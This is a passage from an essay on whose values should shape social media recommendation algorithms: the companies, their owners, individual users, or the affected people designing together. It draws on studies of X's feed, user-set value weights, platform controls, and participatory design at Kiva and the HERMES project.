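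A "mistake" here presumably means a departure from Meta's rules, so the figures don't measure whether the rules are good. People still write the rules. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* says that expert teams "set the policies, train the models" and handle high-risk decisions. As software takes over from reviewers, the beliefs of this smaller group of experts matter more and where the reviewers live matters less.

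Meta has also automated some of its search for harms before launch. Fortune (2025) reported that internal documents obtained by NPR show AI would assess product changes, as employees used to, for risks such as harm to young people and the spread of falsehoods. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation from 2020 to 2022, thought some streamlining could help but warned that pushing it too far would lower the quality of review.

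If reviewers in Texas would decide borderline cases differently from reviewers in California, that confirms the argument about designer bias. The staff's values affect what users see, as Stray, Adler and Hadfield-Menell argued. If they would decide the same way, moving the work from California to Texas changes only appearances. Either way, replacing one like-minded group with another does not solve Harding's problem of shared values. A team that mixed people from both states and recorded their disagreements would be a better answer.

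In the same video, Zuckerberg also announced looser rules on immigration and gender and said that Meta would begin recommending political posts again, because people now seemed to want them. Teams in either state would have had to apply those decisions.

### When the company is its owner

If the company chooses the values, the choice may fall to one person. Mark Zuckerberg can make such decisions at Meta because a special class of shares gives him a majority of the votes. Elon Musk had even fewer people to persuade at Twitter after he bought it in 2022.

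Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system*, based on interviews and internal documents, describes an extreme case. During the Super Bowl in February 2023, President Joe Biden's post about the game got nearly 29 million views and Musk's got about 9.1 million. Musk flew back to California to demand an explanation, his deputies told engineers that they could lose their jobs, and about 80 people worked on the problem overnight. According to the report, they multiplied the scores of Musk's posts by 1,000 and exempted him from the rule that stops one account from filling a feed. With that multiplier, a Musk post scoring 0.0005 would rise to 0.5 and come first in a feed where the best other post scores 0.46. Platformer reported that Twitter later lowered the multiplier but kept a boost.

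*Elon Musk says Twitter will sue a 'disgruntled employee'* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Musk called the article "bogus" and blamed a disgruntled employee. He said that his likes and views over six months showed no unusual boost, and that a bug had briefly given replies the same prominence as ordinary posts. The reporters stood by their story. Many users saw a flood of Musk's posts that Monday. The flood included replies, so it fits both accounts. The bug does not explain the multiplier and exemption that the article describes, but the only public evidence for those is the word of unnamed employees.

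*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on X's feed as a whole. It is the full report of the experiment that Nature Asia summarised, which ran for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023 and was completed by 4,965 American users. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one made users 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. It did not change which party they supported.

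The researchers also found that conservative posts were about 20% more likely to appear in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts about 3% more likely. Posts from news organizations were 58% less likely to appear there.

None of this proves that Musk tilted the feed. The experiment compared two feeds under one owner, and Gauthier and colleagues note that an earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, long before Musk took over. A system that optimizes for engagement could produce the same tilt without anyone intending it. To isolate an owner's influence, researchers would need to run the same posts through the ranking code from before and after the takeover, which requires the company's cooperation.

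The experiment also shows the risk of relying on well-being measures. The algorithmic feed shifted users' politics but had no significant effect on their reported well-being, so a company that tested it only with a well-being survey would have missed the shift.

A company accused of serving its owner can reply that newspaper owners have opinions too, and that an owner who drives away users and advertisers loses money. This is partly right. After Musk took over X, the Center for Countering Digital Hate documented a rise in slurs on the platform. X sued the group in 2023, claiming that it had led advertisers to withdraw and cost the company tens of millions of dollars, as APC recounts. A court dismissed the suit in March 2024. Outside criticism may well have cost the owner money, but the critics had to defend themselves in court. The comparison with newspapers is also imperfect, because anyone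 can buy a paper and see its slant, while each user of X sees a different feed.

X can also argue that nobody has to accept its ranking because the chronological feed is one tap away, but 76% of the participants were using the algorithmic feed, the default, when the study began. Leaving that feed does not undo its effects either. After the researchers moved people to the algorithmic feed, they began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts then took up more of their chronological feeds too. By the end, those chronological feeds contained about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

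## The view that each user should choose

X defends its ranking by saying that the chronological feed is one tap away. This defence relies on the principle that a ranking is acceptable if the person who sees it could have picked another, not on editorial freedom. On this view, nobody needs to choose the values for everyone, because each user can choose their own.

The case for letting each user choose starts from disagreement about values. Stray and colleagues accept that no single definition of value could guide every recommender, partly because people disagree about politics and morals and partly because so much depends on context. Unlike a newspaper, which has to settle these disagreements because it prints one front page, a recommender already builds a separate feed for each person, so two users who disagree about how much hostility is tolerable can both get what they want. *Value Alignment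 of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) describes a disagreement that no shared rule could handle, between people who want to avoid unreliable posts altogether and people who want to see the falsehoods their relatives are reading so that they can talk to them about it.

Defenders of this view can add that choosing for oneself matters even when people choose badly. A company that quietly improves someone's feed may do them good, but it hasn't let them decide. If being able to decide is valuable in itself, evidence that the company's feed makes people happier would not settle who should choose.

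The harder problem is finding out what a user has chosen. A company could infer it from the user's behaviour, ask the user, or let the user set the ranking rule.

### Inferring preferences from behaviour

Defenders of engagement ranking see it as a kind of user choice. Economists call preferences inferred from people's actions "revealed preferences". They often trust these more than stated preferences, which are what people say they want, because survey answers may not predict behaviour and respondents may say what they think the researcher wants to hear. Engagement ranking also takes into account the preferences of people who would never open a settings menu.

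The same behaviour can have different motives. In *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, Trattner (2026) gives the example of someone who reads about a serious illness for two weeks because a friend is being tested for it. The test results are reassuring, but the feed may keep showing content about the illness.

The study of 715 X users mentioned earlier shows that the choice of behaviour matters too. The full paper, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), compares each user's ranking of 19 values with the values in different sets of posts, on a scale from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values fairly well, at 0.30, while the values that X's algorithm amplified scored −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans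 (−0.04).

Likes and reposts also matched people's values, with scores between 0.22 and 0.41, but replies did not (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). Twitter's 2023 code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A company that favoured reposts over replies would still infer preferences from behaviour but would produce a different feed. A designer therefore still decides which actions count as a choice. The figures on users' own engagement come from only 961 actions by 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues have not tested whether replies cause the mismatch.

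### Asking people what they want

Platforms can ask users what they want instead of relying only on engagement. A platform can show some users a question such as "How interested are you in this post?", train a model to predict the answers for other posts, and add that prediction to the ranking score. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, report that many platforms already do this and that it can help retain users. Engagement still dominates ranking, partly because people click far more often than they answer surveys.

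Milli and colleagues also ran the most direct comparison of the two approaches. In February 2023 they collected, for each of 806 American Twitter users, the first ten tweets that the engagement algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users rated all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see similar ones.

The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. Users liked the algorithm's selection slightly better overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), but liked its political tweets less (by 0.18).

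The researchers then simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They gave each tweet 1 point for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten highest of each user's roughly twenty tweets. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed. But the improvement came almost entirely from removing tweets by the user's political opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement feed.

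The results depend heavily on how ties between tweets are broken. If a user says "yes" to 14 of 20 tweets, her answers don't determine which ten she sees. Milli and colleagues broke such ties at random in the main simulation. When they broke them against hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply and users no longer saw more from their own side. The users' answers were the same in both versions, so the difference came from the researchers' choice of rule.

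Nobody used either simulated feed, and the engagement algorithm had picked about half the tweets in the pool. With millions of posts to choose from, a platform might find civil posts from opponents that users would welcome.

### What young adults chose for someone else

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026), a study of Americans aged 18 to 24, reports a more encouraging result about political variety. Each participant scrolled through eight posts for a minute, reacting naturally, then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to how much of each kind they wanted in an ideal feed. Kim and colleagues counted a gap when a participant engaged with low-quality news but gave that kind of content one coin or none.

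Of the 38 people who reached this test, 34 showed a gap. The researchers dropped the other four and interviewed 20 of the 34, so the interviews can't show how people without a gap think about their feeds. As a group, the 20 gave more coins to high-quality sources but did not engage with them more.

In the interviews, participants built a news feed from 15 posts for an invented liberal activist, undecided 18-year-old or young conservative. Their feeds resembled an engagement ranking less than random selections did. They put more trustworthy sources near the top and kept about as much political variety as the engagement ranking. One participant placed Fox News and CNN side by side so that the reader would see more than one kind of content.

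These participants kept opposing views, while Milli and colleagues' simulation removed them, possibly because the simulation scored tweets one at a time. Suppose a conservative user says "yes" to 12 conservative posts and is indifferent to 8 liberal ones, but would like two or three liberal posts in any ten. If posts are ranked by her answers, her top ten will all be conservative. To get the mixture she wants, she needs a rule about the whole feed, like the one X uses to stop a single author from filling it.

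The participants in Kim and colleagues' study were also choosing for someone else, and people may want balance for others more than for themselves. The feeds they chose are good evidence of what young adults would do as designers, but weaker evidence of what they would choose to read every day.

Four of the 20 built feeds much like the engagement ranking. Two did so on purpose, because they took the company's point of view. The other two wanted educational and trustworthy feeds but didn't know which outlets were reliable. This is a problem for any version of the view that each user should choose, since people can know what they value and still not recognize it in a list of headlines.

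### Learning values through repeated feedback

One survey cannot cover every situation, so Stray and colleagues propose that recommenders learn values interactively. The system keeps an estimate of what the user wants, repeatedly prompts the user for feedback, and updates the estimate each time.

In a simple version, a user is equally likely to put accuracy first or entertainment first. The system offers her a dry but reliable report and a funny but doubtful one. Past data suggest that people who put accuracy first pick the reliable report 80% of the time, and people who put entertainment first pick it 30% of the time. If she picks the reliable report, the probability that she puts accuracy first rises from 50% to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.3), or 73%. If she makes the same choice with a second, similar pair, it rises to 88%. The system should ask about pairs on which the two kinds of people differ,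 because it learns nothing from pairs they would answer alike.

Stray and colleagues also mention inverse reward design, a method that treats an instruction as evidence of what someone wants, given the situation they had in mind, instead of applying it literally in every situation. For example, a user who asks for fewer disaster videos during a week of foreign earthquakes probably still wants to hear about a flood in her own town.

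People may judge better in hindsight, too. Stray and colleagues suggest showing users a summary of their past month's recommendations, giving them time to think, and asking how well the recommendations matched their goals.

All these methods can find only the values that designers have allowed for. In the example above, a user who mainly cares about kindness would be recorded as valuing some mixture of accuracy and entertainment. The feed can also change the person giving the feedback. In Gauthier and colleagues' study, X's algorithmic feed changed whom participants followed. Any preferences they gave afterwards would partly reflect the feed's influence.

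### Letting users set the weights

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues went further and let people rank their own X feeds by their values. They used psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition, achievement and power. A language model, GPT-4o, scored each post from 0 to 6 for how strongly it expressed each value. On a test set of 4,562 posts, the model's scores were slightly closer to the average human rating than a typical rater's were.

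The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1. To get a post's total score, the system multiplies the post's score for each value by the user's weight and adds the results. For example, a user might set caring to 1, achievement to 0.5 and power to −1. A post about neighbours repairing a school that scores 5 for caring and 2 for achievement would then total 6. A boast about a hostile takeover that scores 6 for achievement and 5 for power would total −2.

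The first experiment, in March 2025, had 141 American participants. Each filled in a 57-item questionnaire on how important the 19 values are to them. They then saw two unlabelled feeds side by side, each with 20 posts drawn from about 270 in their own "For You" feed. One feed was in X's order, and the other was ranked by a single value that the participant had rated highly. Participants had to say which feed contained more of that value.

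Participants were right in 76.1% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. Fifty-two participants got all four trials right, when about nine would have done so by guessing. Participants recognized caring 89.7% of the time and freedom to determine one's own actions 62.0% of the time. They did no better than chance at recognizing avoiding upsetting other people.

In a second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who changed one slider recognized their feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who changed more than one. When participants could use all 19 sliders, the order of their feeds had almost nothing in common with X's order. Some complained of having too many options.

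This shows that people can express values through a ranking rule and notice the result, but each participant took part in only one session, so it's unclear whether they would keep using such a feed. The scoring also doesn't separate posts that oppose a value from posts unrelated to it, because both get 0. For example, a recipe and a post mocking disabled people would both get 0 for caring. A user who asks only for more caring would see more kind posts, but the mockery would not rank below the recipe.

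Most people will never set 19 weights, but third parties can build feeds for them. On the social network Bluesky, someone outside the company can run software that selects and orders posts, and any user can subscribe to the result. Tools such as Skyfeed and Graze help people build these feeds. A birdwatching club could write one rule for all its members, who would only need to decide whether they trust the club. The club would then have as much power over its members' feed as a designer has, but probably less money for research.

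### What the platforms offered by late 2026

Several large platforms added controls in 2026, though most of them work inside the company's own ranking.

- Threads, Meta's text-based network, began in February to accept requests in public posts that start with "Dear Algo". PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* reports that each one lasts 72 hours. A private version followed in June, with requests that last one, three or seven days, according to Сизов (2026), in *Наступний крок еволюції соціальних мереж*.
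- Instagram shows people the topics behind their recommendations and lets them edit the list. The tool reached the main feed in June, as Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*, reports.
- Facebook has let users describe what they want in their own words since October. Hutchinson (2026), in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, adds that it may ask follow-up questions when someone taps "Interested" or "Not interested".
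- TikTok has keyword filters and topic controls, but Trattner notes that the topic controls do not remove a subject entirely.
- X offers its chronological feed, and Bluesky offers feeds built by third parties.

None of these companies seems to have published how many people use the controls. The closest evidence is that most of Gauthier and colleagues' participants were using X's default feed when they joined the study.

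The European Union's Digital Services Act requires some choice. The largest platforms must offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling the user. A platform that offers several ways of ordering items must also make those options easy to reach.

### Designers still write the menu

Most of these controls work by topic. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) suggests asking for more posts during a live basketball game, or fewer about a TV show the user hasn't caught up on. A list of topics would be little help to someone who wants kinder posts about every subject. Companies also decide which requests to act on. Hutchinson's *Instagram tests more algorithm controls* (2026) says that Instagram's June experiments failed to address some of users' biggest requests.

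Users who can make requests in plain language aren't limited to a fixed list of options, but the company still decides how much a request counts. Facebook combines the request with the signals it already uses. In the worked example at the start, post B led post A by 0.46 to 0.30 before the toxicity penalty. If a user asks for less hostility, the order changes only if the company lets her request lower B's score by more than 0.16, and she can't see whether it does.

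Trattner proposes giving some requests a guaranteed effect. If a user pauses a topic for a month, it should stay paused even if she reads one related article in the meantime, and the platform should tell her what will fill the space. For softer requests to "show less", the platform could still adapt to her behaviour. Outsiders could test compliance by checking whether an excluded topic comes back early.

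Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution* (2026) describes customization as a way for platforms to boost engagement. Users and companies both benefit when the controls users want also keep them scrolling. But a control that helped people spend less time on the app could easily fail the tests a company uses to decide what to launch. Third-party feeds are less likely to have this problem because their builders don't necessarily need to make money from attention.

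Defaults are a bigger problem, since they determine what most people see. One of Kim and colleagues' participants pointed out that existing controls are often hidden in settings. Some people who keep the default are surely happy with it, but others may not know about the alternatives or have time to compare them. A platform could test whether people keep a default because they prefer it by randomly assigning new users to different defaults. If most users keep whichever default they get, then keeping it is poor evidence that they prefer it.

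Asking everyone to choose a feed when they sign up would help, as would letting people delegate the choice to an organization they trust. Platforms would still need a reasonable default. Trattner, who wants much stronger controls, also says that controls cannot replace safe defaults for people who never open the settings.

### People who did not choose

Suppose a false rumour spreads about a teacher in a town with 10,000 users. If 9,000 of them choose feeds that filter out rumours, 1,000 people still see it, and they may well be the ones most likely to believe it. The teacher can remove the rumour from her own feed, but that doesn't stop other people from seeing it.

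Creators depend on other people's settings too. If most listeners ask for familiar music, new musicians lose their audience. Nobody owes a musician their attention, but a listener who wants there to be new musicians in ten years can do almost nothing to bring that about by adjusting her own feed. Stray and colleagues compare such cases to pollution and public goods, where individual choices add up to a result that few people wanted. Users also cannot use their own settings to express a preference about what other people see.

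Defenders of user choice can reasonably answer the worst cases by having platforms remove defamation, threats and other unlawful posts for everyone, while users decide how everything else is ranked. Countries with libel laws similarly let people pick their own newspapers. This approach works less well for lawful harms that build up slowly, such as those from repeated posts expressing contempt for one group.

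Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting personal control. For example, a user could reduce posts that express tolerance, but not below the level found in the lowest tenth of all users' feeds. That would keep most of the benefit of choice while preventing people from shutting out a value completely. But someone has to set the limit, and a user who doesn't trust the company to choose her values has little reason to trust it with that decision either.

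## The view that the people affected should design the system together

A limit on how far users can customize their feeds affects both the users and everyone who wants to appear in those feeds, so perhaps they should set it together. A musician who loses her audience when listeners ask for familiar songs would work with listeners to decide how much new music a feed contains, and engineers would explain what each option would do. This is participatory design, in which the people affected share the decisions instead of only answering questions about them.

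### From trade unions to office software

Participatory design began in Scandinavia in the 1970s as part of a movement for democracy at work. Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues (2025), in *Recommending With, Not For*, explain that early projects supported trade unions so that workers could influence the technology they used and the conditions they worked in. One strand taught workers about new technologies and helped their unions bargain with employers, as Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) recount in *Power to the People?*

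The movement held that users should take part in design and that power should shift towards people who have little of it. A project can do the first without the second. For example, typesetters who know how a newspaper page is put together can help engineers build a better layout program but have no say in whether it is adopted. If power has shifted as well, their union can also reject a program that would put half its members out of work.

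Large American companies mostly adopted only the practice of involving users. In the 1970s and 1980s, they brought office workers into the design of office technology to improve their products and save time and money. Birhane and colleagues note that the process didn't need to benefit the workers who took part and was very unlikely to empower them. In 1969, Sherry Arnstein had ranked forms of citizen participation on a "ladder" by how much power citizens gained. She called participation without a redistribution of power "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless".

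The same distinction applies to the controls that platforms now offer. Someone who edits her list of topics on Instagram can change her own feed, within limits that Meta sets. Participatory design would give her a share of the power to set those limits.

### Four levels of participation

Ekstrand and colleagues use a four-level scale. The example in the table is an invented music app that plans to add a row of songs by new artists.

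| Level | What listeners and musicians can do | In the music app |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Give opinions when asked | The company shows them a mock-up and asks what they think. |
| Involvement | Contribute to some decisions | They help decide who counts as a "new artist". |
| Participation | Guide the process and help set its agenda | They say the real problem is that the main ranking favours old hits, and the project changes course. |
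| Co-production | Decide goals and outcomes as equals | The new ranking launches only if they and the company agree that it works. |

The level of participation depends on how much power people have over decisions, not on how many of them a company talks to. A company could interview 10,000 musicians and still only be consulting them, while 12 musicians who can block a launch have reached co-production.

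### Designing with people as well as for them

Designers usually spot an opportunity, test ideas on past data, perhaps show an early version to a few users, and then run an experiment on the live system. Users mostly evaluate the designers' ideas, and only through the clicks, purchases or survey answers that designers chose to record. Ekstrand and colleagues argue that the resulting system prioritizes the designers' values, supplemented by what the designers think other people value. They consider this a particular problem for recommenders meant to do social good, because somebody has to decide what counts as good.

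This case for participation rests partly on knowledge and partly on fairness. Careful interviews might be enough to learn what musicians need. But if musicians are entitled to a say in a system that affects their income, interviewing them is not enough. Ekstrand and colleagues make the stronger demand that designers give up the final decision.

They go through a recommender's development stage by stage. Defining the problem means finding out what people need, without assuming that they need a recommender. Listeners may want to hear about new releases, artists may want their new songs to compete with their old hits, the operator needs a profit, and developers want to keep their jobs. Focus groups may be enough for some of this work, as long as participants gain more power later.

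Designers often make the first list of groups to invite, and people who join early can add others. A community may also start the project itself. For example, a collective of artists might want a recommender that helps buyers find their work, and the artists would then be involved before any designer.

The whole team then designs the system. Members agree on its objective and decide where recommendations appear, what makes an item eligible or ranks it higher, which data the system may use, and who can opt out. They will sometimes want incompatible things. They could agree on how to prioritize their goals or take a vote, though the choice of voting rule can change the result.

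Evaluation is harder to share, because much of it is statistical. A songwriter can judge the songs an app recommends to her, but she can't tell from her own feed whether the app shows her work to one listener in a hundred or one in ten thousand. Ekstrand and colleagues want participants to help choose the metrics, review the data and interpret the results, and say this will take substantial research. Under full co-production, participants have as much authority as designers to decide whether the system is ready to launch.

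A project on digital archives has tried part of this. *A Multistakeholder Approach to Value-Driven Co-Design of Recommender System Evaluation Metrics* (2025) describes focus groups with 25 people, including some who almost never use such a platform but whom its recommendations may affect. The researchers turned what participants said into evaluation metrics.

After launch, the team decides what the operator must keep measuring, reviews the system regularly, and can change or remove it. This matters because some problems appear only once people use the system, such as the posts that people on X began writing to attract replies.

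Designers still have a lot to contribute, because they know what is technically possible and can warn the team when two sensible rules would cancel each other out. Ekstrand and colleagues don't want them reduced to writing down other people's ideas. But even with one vote each, designers could have more influence than anyone else, because they control the data and the other members depend on them to learn what a proposal would do.

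Ekstrand and colleagues expect this approach to start with small systems that have a well-defined use, because a team of manageable size cannot represent a global population. One of their examples is a tool that helps schoolteachers find reading material. Teachers told researchers that search engines often led them to texts behind paywalls, and that they wanted free texts that suited their pupils' interests and reading level. A dozen teachers could cover most subjects and age groups in a school district.

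On this view, global designs will probably combine lessons from many local projects. That seems plausible for methods, such as ways to explain a metric to people who don't know statistics, but less so for values, because two communities may want opposite things from the same ranking. Starting small also means that the most influential recommenders will change last.

### What fairness means at Kiva

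Even an organization that cares about fairness, such as the American non-profit Kiva, has much to discuss. People lend $25 or more through Kiva's website to borrowers whom banks underserve, usually with the help of a local organization that Kiva calls a lending partner. By early 2026 Kiva had lent $2.4 billion to 6 million borrowers, according to Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026) in *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*. A loan typically stays on the site for up to 30 days. One employee told researchers that Kiva likes to have slightly more loans than money to fund them, so the site's ranking of loans helps determine whose loans go unfunded.

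In *The Many Faces of Fairness*, Smith, Buhayh and colleagues (2023) interviewed 23 Kiva employees about how they apply fairness in their work and found four meanings of fairness, each of which favours different people.

| Fairness means | Loans that would rank higher | Who benefits most |
|---|---|---|
| The best overall results | Those with the most impact, or those most likely to be repaid | Borrowers, if Kiva stresses impact; lenders and Kiva itself, if it stresses repayment |
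| Equal opportunity | Those that usually struggle to attract money | Borrowers |
| Respect for lenders' judgement of who is worthy | Those that lenders already tend to choose | Lenders |
| Doing one's duty | Depends on which duty comes first | Lenders, borrowers and lending partners |

These meanings conflict in practice. High-impact loans are often risky because they go to people in a weak financial position. One employee replied that safe loans can also have a large impact, since a lender who gets her money back can lend it again. If she relends the same $25 whenever a borrower repays it, the money funds 25 loans on average when the chance of repayment is 96%, but only 10 when it is 90%. Each riskier loan would have to do two and a half times as much good to make up the difference.

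Equal opportunity is ambiguous too. Women around the world have less access to finance than men, but on Kiva their loans get funded more easily. A designer who wants to help the disadvantaged group could therefore promote either women or men.

Lenders' preferences are another difficulty. Some won't lend to a beauty salon because it doesn't seem important to them, and one employee worried that photographs favour borrowers who smile. Ranking loans by popularity reinforces these preferences, but lenders may leave if Kiva pushes against them too hard.

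For *Fairness and Transparency in Recommendation*, Sonboli, Smith and colleagues (2021) interviewed 30 people to get users' views on fairness, with Kiva as an example. Few had thought about whether recommenders treat sellers, artists or borrowers fairly, but after a short discussion many considered it important. Some felt that a system that quietly promoted "fair" choices would manipulate them, and wanted to be told about the change and decide for themselves. The interviewees were students at an American university, although Ekstrand and colleagues present this as a study of Kiva's end users.

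### Turning fairness into a formula

Kiva was already using a formula for one kind of fairness by the time the employee interviews appeared. Burke, Ragothaman and colleagues (2022) describe it in *A Performance-preserving Fairness Intervention for Adaptive Microfinance Recommendation*. Most loans reached their target within four days, but the rest tended to stall until shortly before their deadline, when Kiva promoted them again. The team defined fairness as every loan taking about the same time to get funded, and added a row called "Spotlighted by Kiva" for loans that were falling behind.

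To fill the row, Kiva trained 30 models, one for each day a loan can spend on the site. Each day the appropriate model estimates the chance that a loan will fail to reach its target that day. The software draws 100 loans at random, weighted by their chance of failure, and displays the 20 with the highest scores.

In a 20-day test in 2021, the new row replaced one that featured loans to groups of borrowers. Logged-out visitors added loans from the new row to their baskets 126% more often than visitors in the comparison group did from the groups row. For logged-in users, the increase was 38%. Activity in the other rows did not change significantly, and Kiva made the new row permanent.

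This is good evidence that promoting neglected items need not reduce engagement, at least on a charity's website, where people come to help strangers. It is weaker evidence about fairness, because Burke and colleagues measured how often people put loans in their baskets and do not report whether funding times became more equal.

The formula also leaves out most of what the employees talked about. Suppose one loan would pay for a well in a poor village and has a 30% chance of missing its target today, while another would redecorate a fairly prosperous shop and has a 60% chance. The shop's loan is about twice as likely to enter the draw's pool of 100, and if both get in, it ranks higher. Many employees would presumably prefer the well, but the formula has no term for poverty. If Kiva added one, someone would have to decide how much extra poverty should offset a ten-point difference in the chance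 of missing the target, and discussing fairness, even for hours, may not settle that.

Ekstrand and colleagues warn that details obvious to the people who do a job can disappear when engineers translate them into mathematics. One safeguard is to take the draft formula back to the people it concerns. In *Recommend Me?*, Smith, Satwani and colleagues (2024) tried a version of this in four focus groups with content creators and dating app users. Participants described how platforms had treated them unfairly and helped design metrics that might detect such treatment.

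Kiva next held a set of workshops for nine employees from five departments between December 2024 and June 2025. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues found that the participants cared not only about who gets the money, but also about whether the site treats borrowers with dignity and whether the process is fair. One participant suggested rotating loans through the best positions, as some farmers' markets do with their stalls. Another worried about "playing God" and proposed asking each lender whether they want to choose a loan themselves or let Kiva choose.

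Participants in every workshop picked three indicators of fairness, but nobody could predict how improving one would affect the others. A popular choice was the rate at which visitors become lenders, which an ordinary business would also track. Participants reasonably argued that more lenders means more money for borrowers, but borrowers might have chosen a different indicator.

No borrowers took part in any of these studies. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues explain that privacy rules kept them from contacting lenders, and that working with borrowers around the world raises problems of logistics, language and ethics. They plan to build a dashboard of fairness indicators for Kiva's staff. On the four-level scale, the employees have reached involvement, but the borrowers have not reached consultation. A commercial platform will probably find it harder to include the people affected than Kiva,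 a sympathetic non-profit that has got only this far after about five years of work with researchers.

### HERMES and its checklist

HERMES, a project that the Slovak research institute KInIT started in July 2024, did include outsiders. Kompan (2026) describes its method in *D2.1 Validated self-assessment and checklist for Trustworthy RS*. Working with an online retailer, the researchers listed the groups that a recommender might affect. They sorted them by how strongly the system affects their values and how much influence they have over its design, and gave priority to groups that were strongly affected but had little influence.

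Participants rated 31 values from Stray and colleagues' list on a five-point scale. They then discussed conflicts between values in three-hour workshops, one for the company's representatives, one for outsiders and one for technical staff. According to KInIT's *Project HERMES*, the company's representatives stressed its goals, outsiders stressed users' well-being and effects on society, and technical staff preferred values they could measure. Separate workshops may help outsiders speak freely, but they mean that the company's managers never have to answer outsiders in person.

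The researchers turned the discussions into a checklist of 23 features, which Kompan then used to assess two sites from the outside. Booking.com had six of the features and lacked eight, and Martinus.sk, a Slovak bookseller, had five and lacked eleven. The rest were marked "N/A", and Kompan notes that some features require inside knowledge to assess. On both sites, the features marked "N/A" include whether the recommender avoids using sensitive information to profile people and whether the company checks for groups at a disadvantage. A company could use the checklist to examine itself, but outsiders could not use it to hold the company to account on these points.

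The checklist also leaves some conflicts unresolved. Under one item, the recommender should take account of categories that users select, such as "LGBTQ+ friendly". Under another, it should not use sensitive information to profile them. A user who selects that category may well be revealing something sensitive, so someone still has to decide what the system may remember. Neither Kompan nor KInIT reports that the retailer has changed its recommender.

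### Objections and safeguards

Many projects described as participatory consist of a single workshop or focus group in which people react to something designers have already made. Ekstrand and colleagues accept this criticism and propose keeping the same team involved after launch. Researchers have maintained long partnerships with organizations such as Kiva, but each employee's workshop there lasted two hours. Ekstrand and colleagues present continuing joint control of a recommender as a goal for future work.

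A company may also hold workshops mainly to look responsive. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, call this "participation-washing". They point out that even when cities require public workshops before approving a building project, the experts may treat them as a formality and ignore what people ask for. They recommend tailoring each consultation to its setting, documenting it, and building a searchable database of participation failures. Birhane and colleagues add that there are no agreed minimum standards for what counts as participation. A simple safeguard would be for the company to publish what participants asked for, what it did and why, so that readers could see whether a workshop had changed anything.

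Participation is also work, and much of it is unpaid. Sloane and colleagues count it as work when users' clicks and ratings improve a company's models, often without the users knowing. They propose asking people for consent, letting them opt out, and compensating them. Researchers already pay workshop participants modestly. Kiva's employees, for example, received $20 each for sessions held during their working day. Paying users for their clicks would be much harder, and might encourage them to click for the money.

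Co-option is a more serious danger, because a company can use participation to legitimize decisions it controls. Birhane and colleagues compare this to British colonial rule in Africa in the 1920s, which enforced its orders through local chiefs and so appeared to involve the people it governed. They also warn against letting participation replace regulation. The best protection would be to give participants real power, such as a veto over launches, but a company has little reason to do so when a safer ranking earns less. Sloane and colleagues doubt that long-term partnerships based on justice can work well inside companies. A cooperative or a public broadcaster seems a more promising place to try them.

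The objection closest to the argument about designer bias is that designers usually choose whom to invite. In *RelAItionship Building*, Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025) examined how 37 participatory AI projects recruited people and interviewed five researchers. In most of the projects, researchers or practitioners recruited participants, usually through organizations, and mainly looked for future users of the system or people to label data. Some projects left out people the system affected less directly, such as patients when the tool was for healthcare workers. Many projects did not document important details of their recruitment.

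If designers mainly notice harms to people they know, inviting people they know will not help much. Kiva's head of data science suggested the first employees for the 2023 interviews, and those employees suggested others. This is a sensible way to find busy colleagues, but it tends to miss people nobody in the network thinks of. Even Kim, Balloli and colleagues chose their five interviewees from researchers they already knew of, and they acknowledge that this may have caused bias.

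They recommend building relationships with communities, setting up institutions that connect researchers with community groups, and documenting who was invited and how. Projects have tried some of this. HERMES had an explicit rule for deciding which groups came first, and in a few of the 37 projects the community approached the researchers or helped define the problem. Kim, Balloli and colleagues have also started a public database of recruitment methods and lessons learned, which partly provides the database that Sloane and colleagues wanted.

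Better recruitment doesn't give participants the authority to decide for everyone else. Suppose Kiva overcame the practical obstacles and nine borrowers helped write its ranking rule. They would know things about borrowing that its employees don't. But millions of other borrowers would have to live with the result, even though they didn't choose those nine and couldn't replace them.

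## The view that the public should decide, through votes, assemblies and law

On this view, the values in a large recommender should come from institutions that can speak for everyone it affects. Citizens can replace a parliament, a power Kiva's borrowers did not have over nine people on a design team. A birdwatching club can choose the values in its own feed, but X's feed can also affect people who don't use it. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, the feed shifted users' political priorities, and those users vote in the same elections as people who have never opened the app.

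Stray and colleagues write that individual values often operate over a shorter time than societal ones. Everyone in a town might enjoy a feed without local news, but after five years hardly anyone would know what the council was doing. A user who objected could do little about this by changing her own settings.

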